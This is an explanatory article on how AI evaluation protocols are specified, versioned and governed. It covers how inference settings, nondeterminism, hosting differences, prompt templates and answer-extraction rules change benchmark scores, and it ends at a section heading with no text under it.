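# How to specify, version and govern an AI evaluation protocol

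## What is an evaluation protocol, and why does it need a version?

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do. An evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, checks its answers or actions, and works out a score. The evaluation protocol is the procedure that produces the score. It includes every choice, apart from the model itself, that could have changed the score, such as the wording of the prompts, the time the model gets, the software through which it uses tools, the machine it works on and the grading method. According to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026), organisations base decisions on evaluations, including whether to deploy a system, roll it back or grant it autonomy.

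Without a recorded protocol, it can be hard to tell which of two conflicting scores to use. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe trying to cite a model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real bug reports on the code-hosting site GitHub. A paper and a blog post gave scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model from the same provider. The two researchers spent an afternoon on both reports and the benchmark's own code without finding out which score to use. One report had used the official agent loop, the program that sends the model back to work step after step until it finishes or hits a limit, and the other had used a custom loop. Someone had also retagged the official loop in the meantime (a tag is the label that marks a version of a piece of software), so "the official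 loop" no longer identified a definite version.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi think both reports were reasonable at the time. But neither included enough information for a reader to decide whether the two numbers were comparable. This led them to audit twelve well-known benchmark papers. The eight papers on agents averaged 0.38 out of 1 for disclosure.

### The parts of an evaluation

A benchmark is a published set of tasks with a way of grading them. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 tasks, called items. For each item, the model has to write a patch, which is a change to the code of an existing software project. It solves the item if the patch applies cleanly and the relevant tests then pass.

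A trial is one independent attempt at one item. A run is one execution of the whole protocol on one model, over all items and trials, so a run on SWE-bench Verified with three trials per item contains 1,500 trials. The scaffold is the software that assembles the text the model sees, carries out the model's requests to use tools, and decides when to stop. The agent loops in the ten-point case were scaffolds.

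A benchmark usually fixes only part of a protocol. The original SWE-bench paper gave the problems and the pass rule but did not describe an agent scaffold, and later teams used their own. Two teams can therefore truthfully report "a SWE-bench score" after using different scaffolds.

The terminology is not standardized. Many researchers call the scaffold a "harness", but others use that word for the general software that runs evaluations. Moghadasi and Ghaderi use "harness specification" to cover both the scaffold and the machine's software image. "Evaluation" can mean a single set of tasks or the whole activity of testing.

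### Two official accounts

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has written the most widely cited official guidance on the subject, NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation released an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. According to the accompanying announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers language models and agent systems and is mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, deploy or independently test them. The guidance is voluntary and has three parts, on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results, plus a glossary.

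The draft's scope is narrower than its title might suggest. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment from researchers at Princeton, quotes the draft's introduction as saying that it focuses on measuring capabilities, but that many of the practices also suit other properties such as robustness. The researchers asked NIST to make reliability an objective in its own right, because a system can be accurate on average and still fail unpredictably.

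AI 800-2 still appears to be a draft. In early December 2026, the centre's list of updates at NIST showed several newer publications but no final AI 800-2. The newest, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ("SI" stands for super intelligence), opened a consultation, running until 22 February 2027, on a separate document. A missing entry is weak evidence, but no sign of a final version has turned up elsewhere either.

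The other account comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. The network completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, in July 2026 (AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). *Best Practice* defines a protocol as "the full set of operational procedures carried out during an evaluation". These procedures include choosing items, formatting prompts, querying the model and scoring its outputs.

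NIST seems to mean much the same thing. Executive Gov, a news site about the US government, also used the phrase "operational procedures" in reporting what the draft offers on protocol design. The similarity is no coincidence, since the American centre hosted the network's members in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST wrote afterwards that the preliminary consensus there reflected much of the centre's work, including the draft. The network credits AI 800-2 for three principles of protocol design: comparability, resemblance to real use, and control of cost.

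The two differ on agents. The network leaves agent evaluations out of its scope and refers readers to NIST, among others, for guidance on scaffolding and the isolated machines in which agents work. Its glossary therefore defines only three groups of settings, which cover inference, task and scoring. According to The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), another response to the consultation, the NIST draft adds scaffolding as a fourth group, which includes an agent's budget and stopping conditions.

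The environment is a sensible fifth group. An agent that repairs software has to install packages and run tests, and the same scaffold code can do this on a fast or slow machine, with or without internet access. El Filali and Bedar argue that the files, caches and simulated services an agent starts with are part of its input, just as the prompt is.

| Group | What it covers | Example on SWE-bench Verified |
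|---|---|---|
| Inference settings | How the model generates text | Temperature, token limit, reasoning effort |
| Scaffold | How the software around the model runs it | Official or custom agent loop, tools, maximum number of steps |
| Task settings | How the model meets each item and what it may do | Wording of the instructions, all 500 items or a subset |
| Scoring settings | How outputs become a number | Version of the tests, treatment of crashed attempts |
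| Environment | Where the agent works | Software image, processor and memory, time limit, network access |

The boundaries between the parts of a protocol are a matter of convention. A step limit could be listed under the scaffold or the task, and the company that serves the model could be listed under the model or the inference settings. It matters much more that each choice is recorded somewhere.

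### The score as a function

The relation between these parts fits on one line:

score = *f*(model, inference, scaffold, task, scoring, environment) + chance

Here *f* is the average score a model would get over very many repeats of the same run. Chance is the difference between one run's score and that average. It arises because a model can solve an item on one attempt and fail it on the next.

The formula helps with the ten-point puzzle. Suppose that both reports ran all 500 items once, and that the model solves item *j* with probability *p<sub>j</sub>*. If success on one item doesn't depend on success on another, the standard deviation of the score is

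√(Σ *p<sub>j</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>j</sub>*)) / 500.

Because *p*(1 − *p*) is never larger than ¼, the standard error is at most √(¼ / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such runs is √2 times as large, at most about 3.2 points. A gap of ten points is more than three times that, so luck is a poor explanation for it.

But suppose that each team had quietly used only 50 of the problems. The limit on the standard deviation of the difference then rises to ten points, and luck would do perfectly well. Moghadasi and Ghaderi did find papers that report a result on a benchmark without declaring that they used only a subset, usually, they think, to save money. So even the question of whether there is anything to explain depends on a task setting. (NIST has gone further into the statistics in a companion report, AI 800-3, where NIST fits models of chance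 variation to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks.)

If chance doesn't explain the ten-point difference, at least one of the six things inside the brackets differed. The scaffold certainly did, and any of the others may have too, including the model, because providers sometimes point an existing model name at a new model without announcing it. Two scores aren't enough to work out how much of the difference each of the six caused.

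Subtracting a standard allowance for the custom loop would not fix the comparison either. That would work only if *f* were a sum of separate contributions, with each scaffold adding the same number of points to every model's score. There is no reason to expect this, since a loop that helps a weak model recover from formatting mistakes may not help a strong one.

### Repeating, confirming and comparing

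People want a protocol written down for different reasons, and the formula shows that they need different things from it.

Someone who wants to repeat a run must keep everything inside the brackets the same. The new score should then differ from the old one only by chance. A larger difference means that one of the runs contains a mistake or the record is incomplete. This aim requires the most detailed record, because a setting nobody thought to record can change the score. Repeating a run may be impossible with a commercial model, since the provider can withdraw or change the model. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ask for the date of the run for this reason.

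A successful repeat doesn't prove that a result is correct. If the grader wrongly rejects some correct patches, it will reject them again, and the second team will get the same wrong number. A better way to check a conclusion is to have another team test it with its own scaffold, prompts and perhaps tasks. If the first team concluded that a model can fix about half of ordinary software bugs, and the second finds roughly the same with a different protocol, the conclusion probably doesn't depend on a quirk of either one. Differences between the protocols are useful here, but both teams still need to write their protocols down so that people can work out why any results disagree.

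The simplest way to compare two models is to change the model and hold the other five things fixed, so that any difference in scores comes from the models or from chance. Outsiders don't need to be able to repeat the run. A company can put two models through its own secret pipeline and learn which does better there. Conversely, two runs can each be fully documented and still not be comparable, because one used the official loop and the other did not. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats reproducibility and the comparability of scores as separate signals about a published result.

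People disagree about how much to hold fixed. The network says that grading should always be the same for all models, but that prompts and inference settings may vary if the aim is to measure each model's best performance.

El Filali and Bedar attribute much of the confusion about benchmarks to a similar failure to distinguish purposes. A developer wants to know whether the latest change broke anything. If a small model drops 20 points on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, after a refresh of its training data, the developer needs to notice the drop, and the exact score hardly matters. A user wants a ranking to help choose a model. A scientist wants to know how well machines can reason. The developer and the user are both comparing models, so a fixed protocol serves them well even if it is somewhat arbitrary. The scientist's claim is about reasoning in general, so it should hold under different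 protocols, and El Filali and Bedar consider this kind of evaluation the most fragile.

### What a version adds, and what governance adds

A protocol has a version when its name identifies exactly one set of choices. The name "SWE-bench Verified with the official loop" covers many sets, because it doesn't specify the token limit, the time limit, or whether the choices date from before or after the retagging.

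Ordinary software labels don't solve this by themselves, because people can move them. Anyone who maintains a Docker image, a packaged copy of the software on a machine, can put new contents under an old tag. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore gave papers only partial credit for naming a tag. For full credit, a paper had to give a digest, a short code calculated from the image's contents that changes if they change. A readable version number is still useful, and the network recommends one like "v1.0.0", but it has to refer to a record that fixes each component.

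With such names, the afternoon's work would have taken about a minute. The reader would have seen two different versions and looked up how they differed. They would then have known that the numbers were not directly comparable and which extra run could make them so, though they still would not have had a corrected score.

A version number does not guarantee that a protocol is good. Moghadasi and Ghaderi say that they scored disclosure, not correctness, and a protocol with a broken grader can still be versioned correctly. Versioning also doesn't stop anyone from choosing the protocol to suit the result. A company could test its new model under five properly named versions and publish only the one with the highest score, without saying anything false in its announcement.

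Governing a protocol means setting rules about who may change it and when. Some changes are plainly needed, because graders have bugs and a time limit that was generous last year may be cutting off models that now work for hours. The rules have to allow these changes but make it hard to change a setting because the score was disappointing. The network advises evaluators to log each change, with the reason for it and its effect on results, and to make adjustments using items kept separate from those behind the reported score. Openness also helps. Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, point out that private methods, code and data are harder for others to scrutinise.

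Who decides matters more when a score has consequences. El Filali and Bedar argue that evaluations of agents now contain an organisation's risk thresholds and its conditions for letting a system act alone, so engineers should not be their only owners. On their account, whoever edits the grading code may also be editing a safety rule. Protocols now have a role in law too. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires certain providers of general-purpose models to evaluate them under "standardised protocols", but it gives little guidance on what those should contain. El Filali and Bedar observe that this leaves providers to work out the definition themselves.

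## Which inference settings must be recorded, and why can identical settings give different answers?

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model turns these scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Most inference settings change how the software draws tokens or when it stops.

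### From scores to a token

Temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>* and the temperature is *T*, the token's probability is

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>* / *T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>* / *T*).

If three tokens have scores 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials at temperature 1 are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the scores before the exponential, and the probabilities become 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The lowest-scoring token then comes up about once in 63 draws instead of about once in 11. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software uses greedy decoding instead, which takes the top-scoring token every time.

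Two further settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the *k* most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With top-p at 0.9 and temperature 1, the first two tokens in the example add up to 0.910, so the software drops the third and rescales the other two to 0.731 and 0.269. A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, and together the unlikely ones can create a noticeable chance of drawing a bad token in the middle of a long calculation. Hosted services commonly leave both filters off, while programs for running models locally often keep the top 40 or 50 tokens.

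If nobody sets the temperature, the evaluation code uses its default, which differs between implementations. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares four public implementations of GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. The default temperature was 0 in one (for models accessed over the internet), 0.5 in two and 1.0 in the fourth. Epoch AI then varied the prompt and temperature on one open model, gpt-oss, and got average scores from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, chance alone could produce that spread, so the experiment doesn't show whether temperature affects scores on this test.

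For some models, the wrong sampling settings clearly distort benchmark scores. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, kept hearing about strange benchmark scores for Kimi K2 Thinking. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of the cases to misused sampling settings. Moonshot's own service now enforces temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95 whenever the model reasons before answering, so an evaluator whose protocol always requires temperature 0 can't follow it there.

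### Length, stopping and effort

The maximum number of output tokens can reduce a score to near zero, even though it looks like a budget setting. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) varied only this cap while running the open model Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems.

| Cap on output tokens | Accuracy | Answers cut off by the cap |
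|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

The 256 row is the most likely to mislead, because 51.55% could pass for a mediocre model's score, while nobody would believe 0.08%. The share of answers that hit the cap reveals the problem, so it belongs next to the score. Relying on the default cap doesn't help, since some libraries stop after a couple of dozen tokens and some hosted services let the model run to its own limit.

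Stop sequences are strings, such as a blank line or the word "Question:", that make the software cut the text off as soon as the model writes one. Evaluators used them to keep older models from inventing another question after answering the current one. If a blank line is a stop sequence, a newer model that puts one between its working and its answer would be cut off before the answer. By default, the only stop sequence is usually the model's own end-of-answer marker.

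Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a setting for reasoning effort influences how much they write. This setting can change which tasks a model can do. Simon Willison, a software developer, had Qwen3.8 27B add numbers spelled out in words. Without reasoning, the model got many of the longer sums wrong. At medium effort it got nearly every sum right, although this was an informal test with one attempt per sum.

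The record must include both the reasoning effort and the token cap. When Verma switched reasoning on and left the cap at 256 tokens, the model used all 256 on reasoning, gave no answer, and scored 8.4%. With reasoning off, the same model scored 51.55% under the same cap. Someone who saw these scores without the cap would conclude that reasoning makes the model worse at arithmetic.

The default effort varies by model and can change with a new release. *LLM regression testing* (Arnob, 2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation, which gives medium as the default for Claude Opus 5.5 and advises users to test several levels instead of carrying over an older model's setting. The chosen setting can also fail to reach the model. When Epoch AI sent requests for gpt-oss through OpenRouter, which forwards them to many different hosts, Amazon Bedrock did not receive the effort level correctly, so low, medium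 and high effort all performed the same there.

### Seeds, templates and defaults nobody typed

The random draws come from a number generator, and the seed is the number that starts it. The same seed and the same probabilities give the same draws. If no seed is set, the software normally picks a new one each time.

Arnob measured how much this changes a score. On one day in September 2026, a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, answered the same 150 GSM8K problems ten times at temperature 0.7, with the same prompts and host. The scores ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%. Of the 45 pairs of runs, ten differed by three points or more, which a careless reader would take for a real change in the model. A fixed seed would hide this variation by repeating the same draw, without bringing the score any closer to the model's average. Hosted services do not promise even that repeatability, and OpenAI warns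 in its documentation, which Arnob also quotes, that a seed does not guarantee identical output.

The chat template is easier to overlook. It is the rule for joining the instructions, the user's message and any earlier turns into the single string a model reads, with special markers between them. It normally comes with the model, and a model trained on one arrangement of markers can do badly with another. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post about running Kimi K2 on the widely used vLLM software, recommends only copies of the model whose template dates from after a particular correction. The name "Kimi K2" also covers earlier copies, so recording the name alone doesn't identify the template.

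Such details can change a score substantially. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same open models on a reference implementation and five inference engines, the programs that load a model and generate its text. They kept the weights, prompts, hardware and explicit settings the same and used greedy decoding throughout. A 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek R1 scored 78.47% on GSM8K with the reference implementation and 61.87% with Ollama, a popular program for running models at home.

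Two defaults accounted for most of the gap. Ollama applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. This is a problem in mathematics, where the same numbers often recur. Turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.67 points. Ollama also inserted an extra start-of-text marker, even though the researchers had applied the template themselves and set Ollama to leave the text unchanged. Removing the marker raised the score by 7.35 points. The two gains add up to more than the whole gap, which illustrates why the effects of settings can't simply be summed.

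A list of the settings an evaluator chose would have missed both, so the record has to include the engine, its version, and the values the engine actually used.

### Why temperature 0 is not enough

Greedy decoding makes no random draws, so identical scores always produce identical text. But the scores can change from one request to the next.

Computers keep only a limited number of digits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives the example of a machine that keeps three digits, so it stores 1,230 plus 23.4 as 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Rounding happens at every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. On an ordinary computer, adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, but subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

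A model's token scores are computed from enormous numbers of such sums, which a graphics processor splits among its many cores. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, showed that answers vary mostly for reasons other than the cores finishing in an unpredictable order, which is a common explanation. It multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result each time.

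The order changes because a server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and its software chooses how to split up each sum according to the size of the batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example with four numbers to add. With one request, two groups of cores share the work and compute (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). With four requests, each group takes whole requests and adds from left to right, ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d*. The last digits can differ, so the scores for one person's question depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

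Usually this makes no difference, but when two tokens are almost tied for first place, a change in the last digit can swap them. The model then generates every later token from the changed text.

Thinking Machines Lab tested how often this happens by sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

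Different wording often doesn't change a benchmark score. In Arnob's experiment, five runs at temperature 0 differed by only 0.67 points, which is one problem out of 150. Verma found that replacing only an engine's attention code changed the text on 39 to 55 percent of prompts, and so measures changes in text separately from changes in score. Agent tests are probably more affected than single-answer tests, because a different command early on changes the files that the agent sees at every later step.

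Thinking Machines Lab removed this variation by rewriting the relevant calculations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 Feynman answers then came out identical. The new calculations were slower. Generating 1,000 short answers from a smaller model took 26 seconds with the normal software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

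Later papers report larger slowdowns and propose faster methods. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that in a batch of 11 requests, one request that needed repeatable output cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%. Its method generates text at full speed and checks it afterwards. *MarginGate* (2026) saves more work by checking only the tokens where the leading choices are close. Zhao and colleagues report that batch-invariant calculation reduces throughput by up to 74%. They avoid it by processing each prompt alone, then filling every batch with dummy entries up to a fixed size, so that the fast standard code always splits the sums in the same way. Their system handled 15 to 324% more work than batch-invariant versions.

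These measures help people who control the server. Even then, Zhao and colleagues promise identical output only when the hardware, the software and the division of the model across processors stay the same. An evaluator with an open model can instead process one request at a time, though this is slower. Pape and colleagues did this, and their scores on maths, science and coding usually matched exactly across twelve seeds, although scores from two of the engines still varied on some tests.

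### What the user of a hosted model cannot see

A hosted model runs on someone else's computer, so the evaluator's first uncertainty is which model answered. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine developers that host their own models. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat available for 19 months while moving it through ten documented releases. Anthropic and Google also have names that move to the newest recommended version. All nine developers offer versioned names as well, but only two publish a list showing which version each moving name currently refers to.

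A versioned name removes most of this problem, though not all of it. According to Anthropic's documentation, as quoted by Arnob, the weights for a given model name are fixed, but the request routing, safety classifiers and sampling code around the model can change. In August 2025, faults in that surrounding system misrouted some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, including 16% of them in the worst hour. Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the drop in quality that users were complaining about. Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that lets outsiders confirm that the model being served is the one in the published safety evaluation.

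Anyone can download an open model's weights, and dozens of companies serve them, each in its own way. Many hosts save memory by storing each weight with fewer bits, which is called quantization. Abraham and Bucknall examined seven hosts and found that only one discloses how far it quantizes each model. Willison doubts that disclosure would be enough to predict performance, because a host can also get a model's conventions for calling tools slightly wrong. Hosts may also shorten the context, which is the amount of text the model can take in at once. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists this among the differences it studies, and concludes that a model's name is not specific enough to identify what an application uses.

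Epoch AI tested several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, averaging four runs each. Scores differed by host for every model, and the choice of host affected the newer GLM-4.6 more than it affected established models. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, citing Epoch's chart, reports that GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on the best of 15 hosts and below 40% on the worst.

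Some of those 40 points come from hosting failures rather than worse answers. Some hosts rejected requests, and Epoch retried failed requests up to three times and then marked them wrong, which it doesn't do in its regular evaluations. Other hosts returned empty or truncated answers, or cut answers off below the limit they advertised. These failures matter to users, but a reader who wants to know how good GLM-4.6 is at science should ignore most of them.

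Smaller gaps have appeared when the hosts did answer. In *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, the blogger ndurner cites measurements that put gpt-oss-120b on Amazon Bedrock 6.3 points behind the leading host on GPQA Diamond, and notes that the reported accuracy later improved. The request format can also affect scores. According to Epoch, MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the common OpenAI-style one on a test of customer-service agents. A likely reason is that the common format drops the model's earlier reasoning between turns.

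Hosts rarely seem to serve a different model from the one they advertise. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) identified models by their typical one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound". Of 96 services offering 13 open models through OpenRouter, 92 matched the model they advertised. One, sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, was almost certainly Google's Gemma 4. It usually gave its name as Gemma 4, and its billed token counts matched Gemma's tokenizer. The host replied that it was serving Meta's official release, and the service disappeared from OpenRouter within days. On the day of the audit, four of ten Maverick requests that didn't specify a host had token counts matching this service's. Another mismatch was consistent with the right model running with its reasoning switched off, and the other two remained unexplained.

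More often, Parikh found that services differed in configuration. DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned on practically every request at 11 of 15 services, never at three, and on 38% of requests at one. Some models also received text that the user had not sent. A one-line question was billed as 1,247 input tokens on Grok 4.7 but 12 on GPT-4o, so Grok probably received a hidden prompt of well over a thousand tokens before the question.

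A developer's chatbot is a separate product from its API. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared the two for nominally the same models and found that API scores did not reliably match chatbot scores. A check with three accounts per service found no reliable differences between accounts that would explain the mismatch. Evaluators therefore need to rerun a benchmark when they switch from one interface to the other.

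### What to fix, what to record and what to average

An evaluator can fix everything that goes into the request. Every setting should be sent explicitly, even if it matches the current default, because the default may change. The request should also include the versioned model name and, if it goes through a router, the name of one host, with automatic switching to others turned off. Anyone running an open model can also pin the weights, template, engine, numerical precision and hardware. The host Replicate comes close to this for hosted models. It labels each version with a digest and keeps old versions available, so a later evaluator can request exactly the same one.

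Sending a setting doesn't prove that the server used it. Moonshot's public test kit for hosts therefore begins by checking that they enforce the required parameters. It also includes long mathematical answers, because short tests can miss faults in memory handling and compression. Running a few items at two effort levels would have exposed the Bedrock fault.

The remaining facts about a hosted model can only be recorded. The manifest, the machine-readable record of a run, should include the provider, the model identifier returned with each answer, and the date of the run. It should also include the number of input tokens billed, which can reveal an added prompt, and the reason each answer stopped. If the service returns a system fingerprint, a code that changes with the server's configuration, the manifest should include that too. These records won't let anyone recreate last year's server,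 but they may explain why this year's score is different.

Evaluations need repeated trials because random draws and batching make results vary. Arnob used the variation across the ten runs to estimate that a single run of the 150 problems could reliably detect only changes of about 8 points or more. Five runs would lower that threshold to 3.6 points, and ten runs of 500 problems would lower it to 1.4. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes four times as many. For a hosted model, the trials should cover different hours and days, since runs from one afternoon may all have been affected by the same server fault.

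Repeating an evaluation does not correct a setting that is wrong in every run. Pape and colleagues ran each configuration with twelve seeds, and Ollama's score for the distilled DeepSeek model was 61.87% every time.

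## How do the prompt and the scoring rule change a result?

Even a multiple-choice question takes several steps to score. One question in MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, asks how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation. Of the four options, the correct one is A, that the crisis damaged support for the American model of capitalism. An evaluator has to turn this item into a prompt, get a reply, work out which option the model chose, mark it, and combine the mark with thousands of others. Each step allows at least two reasonable choices, and the score can depend on which the evaluator makes.

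### Turning the item into a prompt

A prompt template is the fixed text into which the software inserts each item. Hugging Face's 2023 analysis *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* shows the templates of three public programs side by side, each containing the financial-crisis question. The first template begins with a line introducing multiple-choice questions about US foreign policy. The second has the same introductory line but adds "Question:" before the question. The third omits the introductory line and puts "Choices:" above the options. All three end with "Answer:".

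Moving the instruction can change a score much more than such small differences do. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five small open models on 500 items per benchmark. On AG News, which asks the model to sort short news texts by topic, Llama-3.2-3B scored 74.7% when the instruction was next to the request for an answer and 27.6% when the text came between them. Separating the instruction from the request lowered every model's score on this test and a similar one with film reviews, by 6 to 47 points. On two sets of longer reasoning questions, the same change moved scores by only a few points in either direction. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that models may treat a single sentence separated from its instruction as text to continue rather than classify, but they did not test this explanation.

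The next choice is whether to include worked examples, which are other questions with their correct answers. MMLU prompts traditionally have five, partly to show the model that it should answer with a letter. Examples can also bias a model towards certain answers, so the protocol should record their order. Hugging Face noted that programs using the same five examples can put them in different orders, but did not measure the effect.

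Strong models can also be sensitive to prompt format. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) compared language models with their company's rule engine on legal questions from the LegalBench benchmark. They attribute the engine's larger leads over GPT-5.4 mainly to the model's sensitivity to prompt format. This explanation is more credible because it goes against the company's interest.

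The labels on the answer options can also change a result. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that replacing letters with numbers completely reversed the ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

### One exam, three scores

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models had much lower MMLU scores there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face traced the difference to the evaluation code. The leaderboard used the LM Evaluation Harness, written by the non-profit group EleutherAI, while Meta had adapted the original code written by the Berkeley team that created MMLU. HELM, a collection of evaluations from Stanford, had a third version.

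The three programs used slightly different templates and different rules for deciding what the model had answered. Suppose the correct answer is A, and after "Answer:" a model gives the word "The" a probability of 0.30, the letter "A" 0.25, and each of the other letters less. The original code compared only the four letters, so it would pick A and mark the item right. HELM took the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, so it would pick "The" and mark the item wrong.

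The Harness ignored the bare letters and compared the probabilities of the complete options, including their text. If an option consists of tokens *t*<sub>1</sub> to *t<sub>m</sub>*, its score is

Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log *p*(*t<sub>i</sub>* | prompt, *t*<sub>1</sub>, …, *t*<sub>*i*−1</sub>).

This rule also requires choosing whether to adjust for an option's length. A four-token option with a probability of 0.5 per token has a total probability of 0.063, while a twelve-token option with 0.7 per token has only 0.014, so the shorter option wins. Dividing each option's summed log-probability by its number of tokens makes the longer option win instead, and either method is defensible.

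Hugging Face ran all three programs on the same models. Some of the scores, in percent, were:

| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

Falcon-40B beat both LLaMA models with the Harness but lost to both with the other two programs. No fixed correction could convert one column into another, because the Harness scored LLaMA-65B almost 15 points lower than the original code did and GPT-NeoX-20B seven points higher.

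Hugging Face did not find a rule that was clearly best. Comparing only the four letters gave high scores, but it also helped weak models by preventing them from answering with anything else. It also requires access to token probabilities, which companies with closed models do not always provide. Volunteers changed the Harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning the whole leaderboard. The change therefore altered what "MMLU on the Harness" meant. Hugging Face did publish the exact code version of each program it compared.

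In 2024, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* criticized developers for reporting scores from non-standard prompting, which made them hard to compare, and cited Google's announcement of Gemini Ultra as an example. Verma reports that newer models' MMLU scores still depend on the rule for reading answers, which can interact with a model's prompt template and with the way it splits text into tokens.

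### Finding the answer in the reply

Most current models write some reasoning before they answer, so evaluators usually let them write and then use code called an extractor to search the text for the answer. Suppose a model replies to the financial-crisis question with "A careful reading rules out B, so the answer is A." An extractor that takes the first capital letter standing alone returns A, but only because the sentence begins with the word "A". One that takes the last such letter also returns A, but from the model's stated answer. One that requires the reply to be a single letter returns nothing.

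Karmakar and Chatterjee made a mistake of this kind in their own pipeline. Their scorer accepted a reply only if it, or its last line, began with the correct letter. This worked when the prompt asked for a letter alone: the five models averaged between 70.5% and 89.7% on ARC-Challenge. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the scores fell to between 9.8% and 19.8%, below the 25% or so expected from guessing. The models often put the letter inside a sentence, where the scorer missed it. Searching the same replies for phrases such as "the correct answer is" raised the scores to between 71.0% and 84.8%.

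Verma isolated the effect of the scoring rule by generating one set of replies to the GSM8K maths problems and scoring it three times. Taking the last number in each reply gave a score of 90.37%. Taking the number after "####", the marker in the benchmark's own solutions, gave 87.87%. A looser search for certain phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%, presumably because a worked solution contains many equals signs before the final one.

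Extraction can also make one model look worse than another. In *AuditKIT* (2026), three open models labelled 100 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The model with the lowest score became competitive once an extractor picked out its labels, and the remaining differences among the three models were not statistically significant.

Grading follows extraction. For a letter, this is a simple comparison, but a question such as "Which group carried out this attack?" can have several correct answers, because hacking groups have aliases. A partly correct list of three causes can earn partial credit or none, depending on the scoring rule. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) found two pairs of very similar cybersecurity tasks in which each task ranked the same ten models quite differently from its partner. The agreement was 0.29 for one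 pair and 0.24 for the other, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The researchers attribute this largely to different rules on partial credit and aliases.

### How large are the effects on recent models?

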